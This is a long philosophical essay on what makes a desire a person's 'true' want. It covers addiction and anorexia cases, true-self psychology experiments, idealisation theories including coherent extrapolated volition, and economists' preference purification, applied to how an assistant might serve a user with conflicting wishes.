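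It is also doubtful that a desire is more truly a person's own because it fits with the rest of their mind. Imagine a young man from a strict church who finds that he is attracted to men. The attraction conflicts with his faith, his plans for marriage and his idea of himself as a good son, while his disapproval of it agrees with all of these. If conflict with a person's other deep attitudes counts against a desire, his disapproval may for now be better integrated than the attraction. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that the attraction is very deep. But then depth would favour the attraction and lack of conflict would favour the disapproval, so we would need a way to weigh the two.

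### Whose wish is it to be thin?

People with anorexia nervosa restrict their eating until they are dangerously underweight, and many refuse treatment. Some, like the unwilling addict, experience the illness as an outside force. The title of *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me*, a study of young people's recovery, quotes one such patient. But others in that study had identified with the illness. Rosie said that "it was all of me", and Amelia described being treated for something that patients may not see as a problem or may not want to lose. *Key-in-session identity negotiations in a first line treatment for adult anorexia nervosa* found the same division in recordings of therapy, where one participant spoke of being "possessed" by the illness and two others resisted the idea that it was separate from them.

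If endorsement makes a desire someone's own, then the wish to be thin belongs to the anorexia patients who endorse it. Many psychiatrists disagree. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (Tan, Doll and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of senior psychiatrists in the United Kingdom. Of those it reached, 686 replied, or about 52%. Some 72% agreed that when patients refuse treatment, they do so under the influence of the illness, and the refusal doesn't fully reflect their true wishes or personality, while 20% disagreed.

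When the same survey asked whether people with severe anorexia want help even while refusing it, 36% of the psychiatrists agreed and 37% disagreed. So at least some of those who doubted that a refusal was fully authentic didn't claim to know that the patient wanted help. They may have been wise not to, because showing that an illness influenced a refusal isn't enough to show that the patient has a hidden wish to accept help.

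Although the illness caused her refusal, the refusal could still be hers, because every desire has causes, including the desire to recover. It might not be hers if the illness prevents her from thinking clearly. In the survey, 87% disagreed that patients with severe anorexia can generally reason properly about treatment. A patient who can't believe that she is in danger resembles the man about to drink petrol, and everyone can accept that she is making a mistake. But *The ability to value* notes that patients who refuse food often pass the standard clinical assessment of whether someone can make her own medical decisions. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* discusses a study of 70 women with anorexia, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full mental capacity and 24 had diminished capacity.

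Some commentators object to the value itself when patients do understand the danger, saying that nobody could healthily prefer being thin to staying alive. *The ability to value* rejects this reasoning because clinicians aren't supposed to decide which values are correct. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a related criticism that some assessments are circular, because the assessor infers from a patient's anorexia that she can't decide for herself.

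Her history looks like better evidence. If she cared about music, her friends and getting into university before she fell ill, and now cares only about her weight, the wish to be thin seems foreign to her. About 70% of the psychiatrists gave a conflict with the patient's earlier personality or wishes at least 5 on a 1 to 7 scale of importance in deciding on compulsory treatment. But people also abandon earlier interests when they fall in love or join a religious order, and we don't usually conclude that they have lost their true wants. If she recovers, she may say that the illness was never really her. That judgement deserves attention, but like the woman's regret at breakfast, it comes from only one of the competing points of view.

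Anorexia also shows a problem with counting integrated desires as a person's own. Young people in the recovery study described giving up friends, family and other interests to restrict their food. As patients lose these, fewer of their remaining desires conflict with the wish to be thin, so that wish becomes better integrated. It would be strange if an illness could make a desire more truly someone's by destroying the desires that opposed it. Arpaly and Schroeder's account could avoid this problem by including a patient's attitudes over many years, but we would have to decide how many, and a patient who has been ill since she was thirteen may have few settled adult wishes from before the illness.

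The doctors may not need to settle any of this. When asked about a 19-year-old refusing hospital treatment, 81% of survey respondents gave the highest importance to whether she would die without it. Preventing a death is a serious reason to treat someone, and people can argue openly about whether it justifies force. Saying she truly wants the treatment makes the decision look easier than it is, because it suggests that nobody is overruling her.

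### Where do observers put the true self?

Philosophers who discuss Huck mostly approve of his kindness, and psychiatrists approve of eating, which may be why they call these the true wants. Suppose we reverse Huck's case, so that a boy whose parents oppose slavery believes he ought to help a runaway, but unexpected contempt stops him when the moment comes. Far fewer people would say his contempt reveals who he really is, though it overrode his principles just as Huck's kindness did.

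In *Value judgments and the true self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave 130 people short descriptions of someone whose behavior had changed in a morally good, bad or neutral way. Participants said whether each change came from the person's *true self* ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), from his *surface self* (things he had learned from society or other people), or from neither. They chose the true self more often for good changes than for bad ones.

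Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the four bad ones and 1.5 of the neutral ones. The effect was about half the size of the original, but still clear. In the alcoholism scenario, 65% of those who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self, compared with 35% of those who read about a change for the worse. If people think about Frankfurt's addicts in the same way, they may sympathise with the unwilling addict partly because they agree that he should stop.

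The pattern didn't hold in every scenario. One about a romantic partner showed no reliable difference, and one about a boss showed the reverse, with 59% attributing the bad change to the true self and only 44% the good one. Perhaps people expect a boss to behave well for the sake of appearances, and so suspect that the bad behaviour is more sincere. If so, they judge whether a change comes from the true self partly by what might have caused it, and not only by whether it is good.

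Another experiment tested whether the result depends on the observer's own values. Newman and colleagues asked 201 people about changes that liberals or conservatives would favour, and each group was more inclined to see the true self in changes that matched its own views. This effect was small in the original but large in the replication. Lee and Feldman had also let participants call themselves independent, which probably left fewer people without firm views in the two groups. Their results on a nine-point scale were:

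| | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The liberal changes included a greedy person becoming generous and someone no longer vandalising abortion clinics, which many conservatives would also welcome. The conservative changes, such as an atheist becoming religious or a gay person becoming heterosexual, are more divisive. That may be why the two groups disagreed less about the liberal changes.

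In these scenarios a person has changed, but in a related experiment he had both attitudes at once, like the young man from the strict church. He believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief. So these observers sided with whichever attitude agreed with their own views, whether it came from reflection or feeling.

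This tendency may affect other judgements as well. Earlier studies had found that people's moral views influence whether they think someone is happy, what they think she values, and whether they call her weak-willed. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) used the same materials in five experiments to test whether beliefs about the true self explain these differences. If they do, someone who thinks early nights are virtuous may be quicker to call the woman's scrolling a lapse than someone who thinks she works too hard.

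### Do the experiments show that there is no true self?

The experiments undermine our confidence in judging what somebody else truly wants. The participants all read the same few sentences, but their answers varied with their politics. When two people confidently give opposite answers about a stranger's true self, at least one of them has no good grounds for confidence, and neither can tell by introspection which one it is.

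The participants may not have been as unreasonable as this makes them sound, because they knew almost nothing about the people in the scenarios and had to guess. Many alcoholics do want to stop drinking, so it would be sensible to guess that a man who stops is doing what he wanted all along. Liberals and conservatives may each believe that most people share their values deep down. At least one side must be wrong, but that would be an ordinary mistake about other people rather than confusion about what a true self is. Even if the participants' answers were sensible guesses about strangers, that wouldn't make their judgments about a particular person in front of them any more reliable.

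It doesn't follow that no criterion is correct, because someone with a stake in a claim can still be right, like a brother who says that his father left him the house. None of the philosophical tests refers to the observer's values. We can ask whether a racist endorses his contempt, or how well it is integrated with the rest of his mind, and an unwelcome answer doesn't mean that the test is flawed. The experiments therefore don't prove the peer view's claim that there is no true want.

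The experiments are a bigger problem for the way philosophers choose among these tests. Philosophers usually check a test against their intuitions about particular people, and reject it if the two conflict. But if those intuitions follow the philosopher's own moral views, as the participants' did, then Huck's case is weak evidence against Watson, because it may show only that we prefer kindness to slavery. To be useful, the case should be paired with a reversed version, in which the boy has good principles and a cruel impulse. Anyone who thinks that feelings reveal the self should then accept that the cruel impulse shows who this boy really is, while anyone who sides with judgement should accept that Huck truly wants to turn Jim in.

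Psychiatrists could apply the same check to a patient who refuses food by comparing her with a hunger striker who understands that she may die. Both put something above staying alive, but many people who doubt that the patient's refusal is her own would accept the hunger striker's. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as evidence that starvation had impaired the patient's thinking before she refused. But if the only reason is that we respect the hunger striker's cause, our judgment reflects our own values and doesn't show what the patient values. Similarly, if an AI company has its assistant act on what users would endorse on reflection, but its staff decide what that is by asking what seems sensible to them, their answer reflects their own values and doesn't show what users value.

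## Would a better-informed version of you know what you truly want?

The company could define a user's true want as what she would want if she had better information and reasoned better, rather than what its staff think is sensible. This criterion is called idealisation, and it is the main alternative to endorsement. What the woman wants at noon and at eleven would both be evidence of what she truly wants, but neither would be conclusive.

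Idealisation is attractive partly because it ties a person's good to her own motives while still allowing her to be wrong about what that good is. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that without this connection, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in her own good.

### Three ways to improve on a person

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, without anyone praising her, rewarding her or telling her what she ought to want. The desire is rational if it would survive this process. For example, a man who grew up poor may hoard money long after becoming rich. If he would lose the urge after dwelling often enough on how safe he now is, his desire to hoard fails the test.

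The repetition matters because people can know a fact without being affected by it. The woman already knows she will be tired at seven. Under Brandt's test, she would picture the morning clearly every time she reached for the phone, perhaps for weeks. If the videos lost their appeal, her desire to watch them would count as mistaken, even though she had no false belief about them.

In 1986, Peter Railton changed the question from what a perfectly informed person would want for herself to what she would want her uninformed self to want. The things she wants for herself may be no use to her uninformed self, who might be lost and need a map that she doesn't. Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want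 clear fluids instead.

Brandt's test and Railton's adviser can give different results for the woman. With perfect information and self-control, she might enjoy twenty minutes of videos and then go to bed, so her desire for them would pass Brandt's test. But Railton's adviser, knowing that the actual woman never stops after twenty minutes, might prefer her not to want any videos tonight.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) adapted the idea for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and someone who hands him box A hasn't helped him.

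In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had planned the murder. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense, so an AI that did it for him wouldn't be helping.

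Yudkowsky's AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where those improved wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version, in which nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be made into paperclips but disagree about much else.

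Each proposal turns "she only thinks she wants to scroll" into a prediction about what would happen to her wants under certain conditions. The prediction can be true or false even if nobody can test it. It can also reveal a want she has never felt. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of someone who would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it. If one of these proposals is right, there is a fact about which of her wants is the true one, so the peer view is wrong.

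### How much of this is correcting mistakes?

Fred is wrong about the boxes in the same way as the man with the petrol, and the weak form of the peer view allows for that kind of mistake. His wish to kill Steve is a different problem, and correcting a factual mistake like that would not fix it.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists eight cases in which people hope idealisation will reveal an error. In one, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is an unconscious robot. In another, Betty is passionate about a cause but would reject her passion if she realised it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice. Denny knows the price of a grand piano would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, but he would give the money only if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet enjoys the thought of a colleague's suffering and wishes she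 didn't.

Carlsmith thinks only Alfred's case, of the eight, is straightforwardly a mistake about means. In the others, the procedure has to favour some of the person's attitudes over others. If Denny vividly imagined the children and then just as vividly imagined thirty years of evenings at the piano, it isn't obvious which he would choose. To get the result most of us would like, we might have to decide in advance which he should imagine more vividly.

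Carlsmith regards idealisation as something like his best guess about value, but he raises a problem for its other supporters. Many of them accept it because they think we can learn from facts about the world how to get what we want, but not what to want for its own sake. If they are right, someone who knew every fact would still have to decide what to do about conflicts among the things she wants for their own sake.

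The woman would be in that position if she knew exactly what she loses by staying up late and still wanted both the free hour and the clear head.

### Can one person compare lives she hasn't lived?

Information about a life includes what it is like to live it, which is a problem for the idea of an adviser who knows everything. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives a person might lead. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable.

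Suppose the adviser must compare two lives, one as a diplomat and one as a fisherman who has never thought of leaving his village. If some things about a life can be learned only by living it, reading about the two wouldn't be enough. But if he lives as the diplomat first, he can no longer experience the village as someone who knows nothing else. He could lose his memory between the lives and recover it at the end, but he would still have to judge them from some point of view. The fisherman, the diplomat and the man who remembers being both might all judge differently.

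Defenders reply that Sobel asks for too much precision. People compare flavours of ice cream without a perfect memory of either, and their choices still have some value. An adviser could likewise compare lives two at a time and be roughly right. If some pairs have no definite ranking, we can accept that, just as we accept that some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Murphy (1999) rejects the requirement of full information but allows that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape the objection.

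That seems right for the woman, who has had plenty of early and late nights and can compare them without knowing what every possible life is like. But a small version of the problem remains, because at noon she has to rely on her memory of the evening, and at eleven at night on her memory of the morning.

Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If learning so much has changed the adviser's character, it is unclear why the woman should care about her opinion. Sobel, whom Murphy quotes, makes the related point that our limitations help shape how we value things. A free hour on a Tuesday is precious to the woman because her time is limited, but an adviser with unlimited time and energy might see nothing precious in it.

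In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. The adviser would then have to respect the kind of person the woman wants to be. This helps when her ideals are clear. But she may want to be both someone her colleagues can rely on and someone who doesn't let other people organise her life, and these ideals are on opposite sides of the conflict about bedtime.

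Perhaps we should ask the person living the life, not an adviser. According to *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. This makes sense for the fisherman and the diplomat. It works less well within a single night, since the woman is leading the same life when she enjoys the videos at midnight and when she regrets them at seven.

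### Does it matter what she learns first?

Much of what people value depends on the order in which things happened to them. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If you had read a different book first, or met someone else, you might have ended up with different values and been equally happy with them. Carlsmith worries that ideal reflection could also depend on order, even if you eventually learned everything.

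There is some evidence that the order of questions affects even careful thinkers' judgements. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who also worked on the two-step task, gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and it influenced which general principles they later endorsed. In a later study, making people wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of a dilemma didn't reduce the effect. These were short questionnaires, so they don't show that the effect would last through years of reflection, but they make it harder to assume that thinking more carefully removes it.

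Imagine two ways the woman's reflection could go. In both, she eventually learns the same facts and has as long as she likes to think about them.

In one course, she starts at noon on a Saturday, after a good night's sleep. She reads what she wrote on thirty mornings after late nights and notices how often she was short with her sister. She can remember only two of the last hundred videos she watched. She concludes that she has been giving up good days for hours she forgets. She then looks at how she spends her evenings for the first time, and finds that on most weekdays she has less than half an hour to herself before eleven. By now she sees this as a reason to change her days. She decides to ask her family for Thursday evenings off, and whatever they say, she wants to be asleep by eleven.

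The other course begins at ten on a Tuesday night, after she has spent the day doing what other people asked. She learns about the half hour first and thinks about it for a long time. She decides that the hour on the sofa is the only part of her day when she isn't being useful to somebody. She also learns that she got the idea of an eleven o'clock bedtime from a work newsletter. When she finally reads the thirty morning notes, she accepts all of them, but she would still rather be tired than have no time of her own.

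On the Saturday course, "she only thinks she wants to scroll" comes out true. On the Tuesday course it comes out false, and her want for an early night looks mistaken instead. She hasn't got a fact wrong or reasoned badly on either course, and on each she can explain away the other result. On Saturday she would say that the Tuesday conclusion came from exhaustion and resentment, and on Tuesday she would say that it's easy to give up an hour of freedom at the weekend, when she has plenty.

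More reflection might make the two results agree. If the Thursday evenings gave her the time alone she needed, she might give up the late nights even after the Tuesday course, because they were only a way to get that time. But if her family couldn't spare her on Thursdays, the disagreement could well remain.

### Who chooses the procedure?

To decide between Saturday and Tuesday by asking which is the better procedure, we would already need to know what she wants, and the procedure was supposed to tell us that. We can say that people do arithmetic best when they are rested and calm, because calm people get more sums right. To say that rest and calm also help people work out what they want, we would need right answers to check against there too.

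Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) gives this objection its standard form, using the example of a watch. You keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch read, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and you would have no reason to charge it. People who define true wants by idealisation believe that the improved person's wants make the answer right. Enoch asks what reason they then have to improve the person first.

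Sobel replied in a 2009 article that they have a reason of their own. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, but what matters is how she would respond to the marriage as it would really be. Information gives her a more accurate idea of what she is responding to. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

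Sobel's reply seems good enough for information. It explains why Lonnie's craving for milk doesn't count for much, without requiring any truth about value beyond Lonnie's own responses. It is less useful for the other improvements people tend to add, such as calm, empathy, consistency or freedom from bias. A calm person's idea of a free hour isn't necessarily more accurate than a tired person's, and may be less accurate.

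A defender might compare wants with colours. On some views an object's colour depends on how it looks to us, yet we still trust daylight more than a red lamp. So it can make sense to prefer certain conditions even when the answer depends on our responses. But people generally agree about which light to use, partly because daylight lets them tell apart things they want to tell apart, whereas they disagree about whether noon or night is the better time to decide when to go to bed.

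Even presenting facts involves a choice. The philosopher David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can be presented vividly in words, pictures or film, and that each may move a person differently. The harm from the woman's late nights could appear as a graph of lost sleep or as a recording of her snapping at her sister. The recording would probably affect her more, but it isn't more accurate than the graph.

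We could let her choose the procedure herself, but Carlsmith finds several difficulties with this. She may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about when to go to bed. We would also be giving her opinions about procedures power over all her other attitudes, although they are attitudes too. And she might choose badly, for example by picking a procedure that made her present beliefs permanent.

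To avoid that, we might ask which procedure she would choose if she were already improved. But we would then have to say what had improved her, which raises the same question again, as happened with desires about desires. Her approval of the procedure afterwards isn't enough. As Carlsmith writes, "Self-ratification is too cheap." Someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could easily make you grateful for it.

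Yudkowsky recognized much of this in 2004. He wrote that different starting definitions of what people want might lead to different final definitions, each best by its own standard, and that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision". He hoped to limit the programmers' influence by having the procedure rewritten according to humanity's improved wishes. But the first version of the procedure would determine which improved wishes were used to rewrite it.

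### Is reflection a contest that one side usually wins?

If the peer view is right, the two verdicts on the woman are no surprise. Reflection is part of the conflict, because it consists largely of putting things into words, comparing futures and giving reasons, which is easier to do for some wants than for others. She can easily give reasons for sleep, most of which sound respectable. It's harder to argue for an hour in which nothing useful happens, since its uselessness is much of what she likes about it.

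If speech belongs to a part of the mind that prefers admirable goals, as in Alexander's model, then asking the woman to talk through her wants lets that part decide between them, and we would learn which want she can argue for best. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, who likes idealisation as a rule of thumb, similarly concedes that a person isn't a single coherent thing, so different ways of improving her could change the balance between her conflicting desires. This is easier to notice in groups, where an early reform can change who has power over all the later ones.

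This is a serious problem for idealisation, but reflection isn't always so one-sided. Someone who has argued for years that she wants to be a lawyer may pay attention, during a quiet month, to the dread she feels every Sunday night and leave the profession. Here reflection favours a want she had always argued herself out of. Brandt's vivid imagining can work in the same way, since it relies on a person's reactions and doesn't require her to defend them. The woman's Tuesday course also ended in favour of the videos.

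The two courses support the claim that the result can depend on which want was strong at the beginning, but not that the articulate part always wins. This means we can't reliably infer her true want from the result. She may still have one, though, because both courses might be poor ways of finding it.

### Would different procedures agree?

The best reply to the peer view is that we can use more than one procedure. Suppose the woman reflected at noon and at night, alone and with friends, in words and in pictures, starting sometimes from the morning notes and sometimes from the missing free time. If she always ended up wanting to be asleep by eleven, it would be hard to argue that the result depended only on who had run the procedure. The obvious explanation would be that something fairly stable in her produced the agreement.

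Agreement between procedures should count for more when they favour different sides. Ten calm reflections at noon might agree only because they all leave out the evening. If she chose sleep even after the Tuesday course, which strongly favoured the free hour, that would be better evidence than the ten reflections.

Carlsmith imagines a machine that produces bliss, and supposes that everyone who spends time in it comes to rank that experience above everything else. If every procedure included time in the machine, the procedures would all agree. But a woman who currently cares about her sister and her work wouldn't have learned that she had wanted the machine all along. Procedures can agree because they all find the same thing in a person, or because they all change her in the same way. To tell which has happened, we would have to check whether she could recognise the result as following from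 what she cares about now.

Nobody knows whether people's reflections would converge. No experiment has come near the conditions that Railton or Yudkowsky describe, and Carlsmith treats convergence as a hope. The questionnaire studies are slight evidence against convergence. People have similar bodies and needs and share many emotions, which is slight evidence for it, but people who want much the same things today could still come to want very different things as each made their values more systematic.

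Complete agreement may not be necessary. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible improved selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If nearly all of them rejected something, it would be a mistake for him to pursue it, even if they disagreed about what to do instead. Though the woman's two courses lead to different verdicts, after either one she would be glad to lose the nights when she stayed up only because she had lost track of time. She also wouldn't want the last half hour before one o'clock if she is bored by then and keeps scrolling out of habit.

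Partial agreement like this is probably the most idealisation can offer in a case like hers. It would be enough to justify an assistant in telling her the time at midnight, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether she truly wants the hour before midnight.

### Should we repair extrapolation or replace it?

Coherent extrapolated volition has had critics from the start, and Yudkowsky reportedly considered it obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a recent essay, argues that nobody can tell whether the process would converge, or on what, and that no replacement has been widely accepted. It proposes defining human values using evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain what humans value and why. The theory would also predict when people make mistakes, especially in environments very different from those in which their instincts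 evolved.

The proposal has some advantages. Researchers can test claims about evolved psychology, at least in principle, and the essay doesn't claim that our instincts rank every possible outcome. For example, we have a clear instinct against killing everyone but none about the moons of Jupiter. An evolutionary account might also help explain the woman's evenings, since her ancestors never had an endless supply of new videos.

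But the account of error has the same weakness as the argument Goetz's readers made about punishment. It counts a response as a mistake if the response is maladaptive, meaning roughly that it doesn't serve the person's evolutionary interests. The essay's main example is caring about AI systems for their own sake, which it calls a category error because our moral instincts evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. Someone could understand all of this and still care about the AI. Her concern would still be an error under this account, but not by her own standards. Evolutionary psychology may be a good guide to what people are likely to want, but it can't show which of those wants are true wants.

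Carlsmith himself suggests treating improved versions of yourself as advisers rather than as a final authority. You can trust them to different degrees and sometimes overrule them. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that had produced it. If this is right, the woman at some point has to decide what matters to her, and before she does there may be nothing for an assistant to discover. That fits the peer view well, but it leaves open what the assistant should do on nights when she hasn't decided, or when she decided one thing at noon and another at eleven.

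Others would keep extrapolation but limit it. The commenter who worried about the balance of power suggests small steps, with each slightly improved self approving the next. Others would give the improved person only moderately more knowledge and time to think than people have now, and stop before the results become strange. Small steps reduce the risk of ending up with an adviser nobody can understand. But the woman followed both the Saturday and Tuesday courses in small steps, and she approved of each step as she took it.

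Yudkowsky's paper already contains some of these precautions. He uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the person as she is now, *spread* for how unpredictable it is, and *muddle* for how much it contradicts itself. If the woman would resent going to bed and equally resent staying up, her want is muddled. As these grow, his AI should become much less willing to do things for people, though it may still prevent what they would predictably regret. If the wants are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

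He was even stricter about one person helping another. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper must accept that, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. This sensible rule would forbid locking the woman's phone against her protests because of a theory about her better self. It is harder to apply if she asked for the lock at noon and then wants it off at eleven, having heard all the arguments both times.

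## Can true wants be worked out from what people do?

If the woman asks for the lock at noon and wants it off at eleven, an assistant might learn which request to obey by studying her behaviour, but not by listening to her more carefully. Many of the mistakes people make follow patterns that psychologists know well. If what a person does is what she truly wants plus some error, we could estimate the error and subtract it to find the true want. Economists call this *preference purification*. AI researchers have tried something very similar, and two of them have proved that behaviour alone can't be enough to work out what someone wants.

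### Would a perfect reasoner choose the cake?

The best-known purifiers are the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They recommend *nudges*, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any, and they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In their standard example, a cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. She has to put something at the front, so any arrangement will influence what they choose. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) interpret Thaler and Sunstein's standard as what the customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

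Some errors are easy to subtract in this way. In some energy markets, several suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often miss the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake. We can rank the tariffs by price without asking customers anything, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less.

Usually there is no such list to check. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12, probably because losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one. That is a poor reason to value a mug more than twice as highly, so somebody seems to have made an error, but we can't tell whether $7.12 is too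 high or $3.12 is too low.

In another experiment, closer to the woman's problem, Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The after-lunch choice may be the clear-headed one, or people who have just eaten may forget what hunger is like.

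Thaler and Sunstein would ask what a perfect reasoner would choose. To test this idea, Infante and colleagues invented SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. Otherwise he is like Joe, a customer who chooses cake or fruit according to which is at the front. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts showed that one was better, he would take it. But they may not settle how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. He will then still feel Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he can follow it without making a mistake in reasoning.

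If perfect rationality required ranking every pair of options, SuperReasoner could make up a ranking, but we would have no reason to think Joe had that ranking all along.

People sometimes make their preferences consistent by thinking harder. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two imaginary choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences were inconsistent under his own theory of rational choice. Suppose a draw from 100 lottery tickets decides the prizes. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so only the first 11 tickets matter, and they offer the same options in both choices.

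Savage then asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a ten-to-one chance of winning $2.5 million. He found that he wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference, and felt that he had "corrected an error". But he could have restored consistency just as well by reversing the first instead. Infante and colleagues point out that he had consulted a third inclination and used it to choose between the other two. That was reasonable, but someone who made the other choice wouldn't have reasoned any worse.

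### Does purification need a little economist in the head?

Infante and colleagues think that purifiers implicitly picture each person as an *inner rational agent* with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell distorts the agent's information and interferes with its decisions, and the economist tries to work out what the agent prefers despite this. Psychologists can explain much about the shell, such as why hunger or a prominent display changes what we choose, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would get complete and consistent preferences.

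One candidate for the inner agent is the slow, reflective system that some psychologists distinguish from a fast, automatic one. Infante and colleagues doubt that it could be such an agent. The slow system evolved later, and Kahneman describes it as helping the fast system with difficult problems. There is no obvious reason why a system that evolved to help with decisions should be able to make all of them alone. Muehlhauser's readers had a similar worry about separating the brain's planner from the systems it evolved alongside.

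Infante and colleagues also criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification in a 2012 book. Hausman holds that preferring one thing to another means ranking it higher after considering everything you think is relevant. Preferences are therefore more like judgements than feelings, and they can be mistaken. He argues that economists who use preferences to measure welfare should try to remove the influence of flaws such as inattention, overconfidence, short-sightedness and weakness of will.

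Hausman replied by questioning whether purified preferences lack a psychological basis, whether there is so little evidence about them, and whether policies should aim to help people choose instead of satisfying their purified preferences. He also distinguished his view from that of the behavioural economists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *On the Econ within* that he didn't fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

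Hausman has a point about the psychological basis. We can say that a customer would have chosen the cheaper tariff if she had noticed it, without supposing that she has a perfectly rational agent inside her. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification along these lines by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be a standard we apply to a person, without requiring a hidden mechanism in her that produces them.

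However, more than one set of preferences can meet such a standard. A student would be consistent if they valued the mug at $3.12 in both situations, or at $7.12 in both. Hausman's list of flaws doesn't help with the woman either, because we can't call her scrolling akrasia and discount it until we know that at eleven she judges sleep to be better.

Infante and colleagues suggest using the same methods for a more modest purpose, which they call *regularisation*. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. The doctor may adjust the answers to fit a consistent model, much as an economist mapping unemployment may have to give a single address to someone with two homes. This makes the data usable, but it doesn't reveal a preference the patient had all along. An assistant could adjust the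 woman's record in the same way, as long as its designers didn't call the result her true want.

### What if we trust only the choices that never change?

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid looking for anything behind a person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that one option is better for someone than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. They write this as

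x P* y if and only if, in every choice situation that offers both x and y, she does not choose y.

A choice situation consists of a set of options and some *ancillary conditions*, such as the time of the decision, the order of a list or the default setting. These conditions may affect what the woman chooses, but we don't count them as part of the options. If she always buys the cheaper of two otherwise identical train tickets, however the website displays them, the cheaper ticket is better for her. If her choice depends on the display, the rule doesn't rank the tickets.

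The rule never ranks options in a circle, with a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, so any finite set of options contains at least one that nothing else beats. It also never overrules a person, because whatever she chooses in a situation that counts is among the unbeaten options. Of all the rules that never overrule her, it ranks the most pairs.

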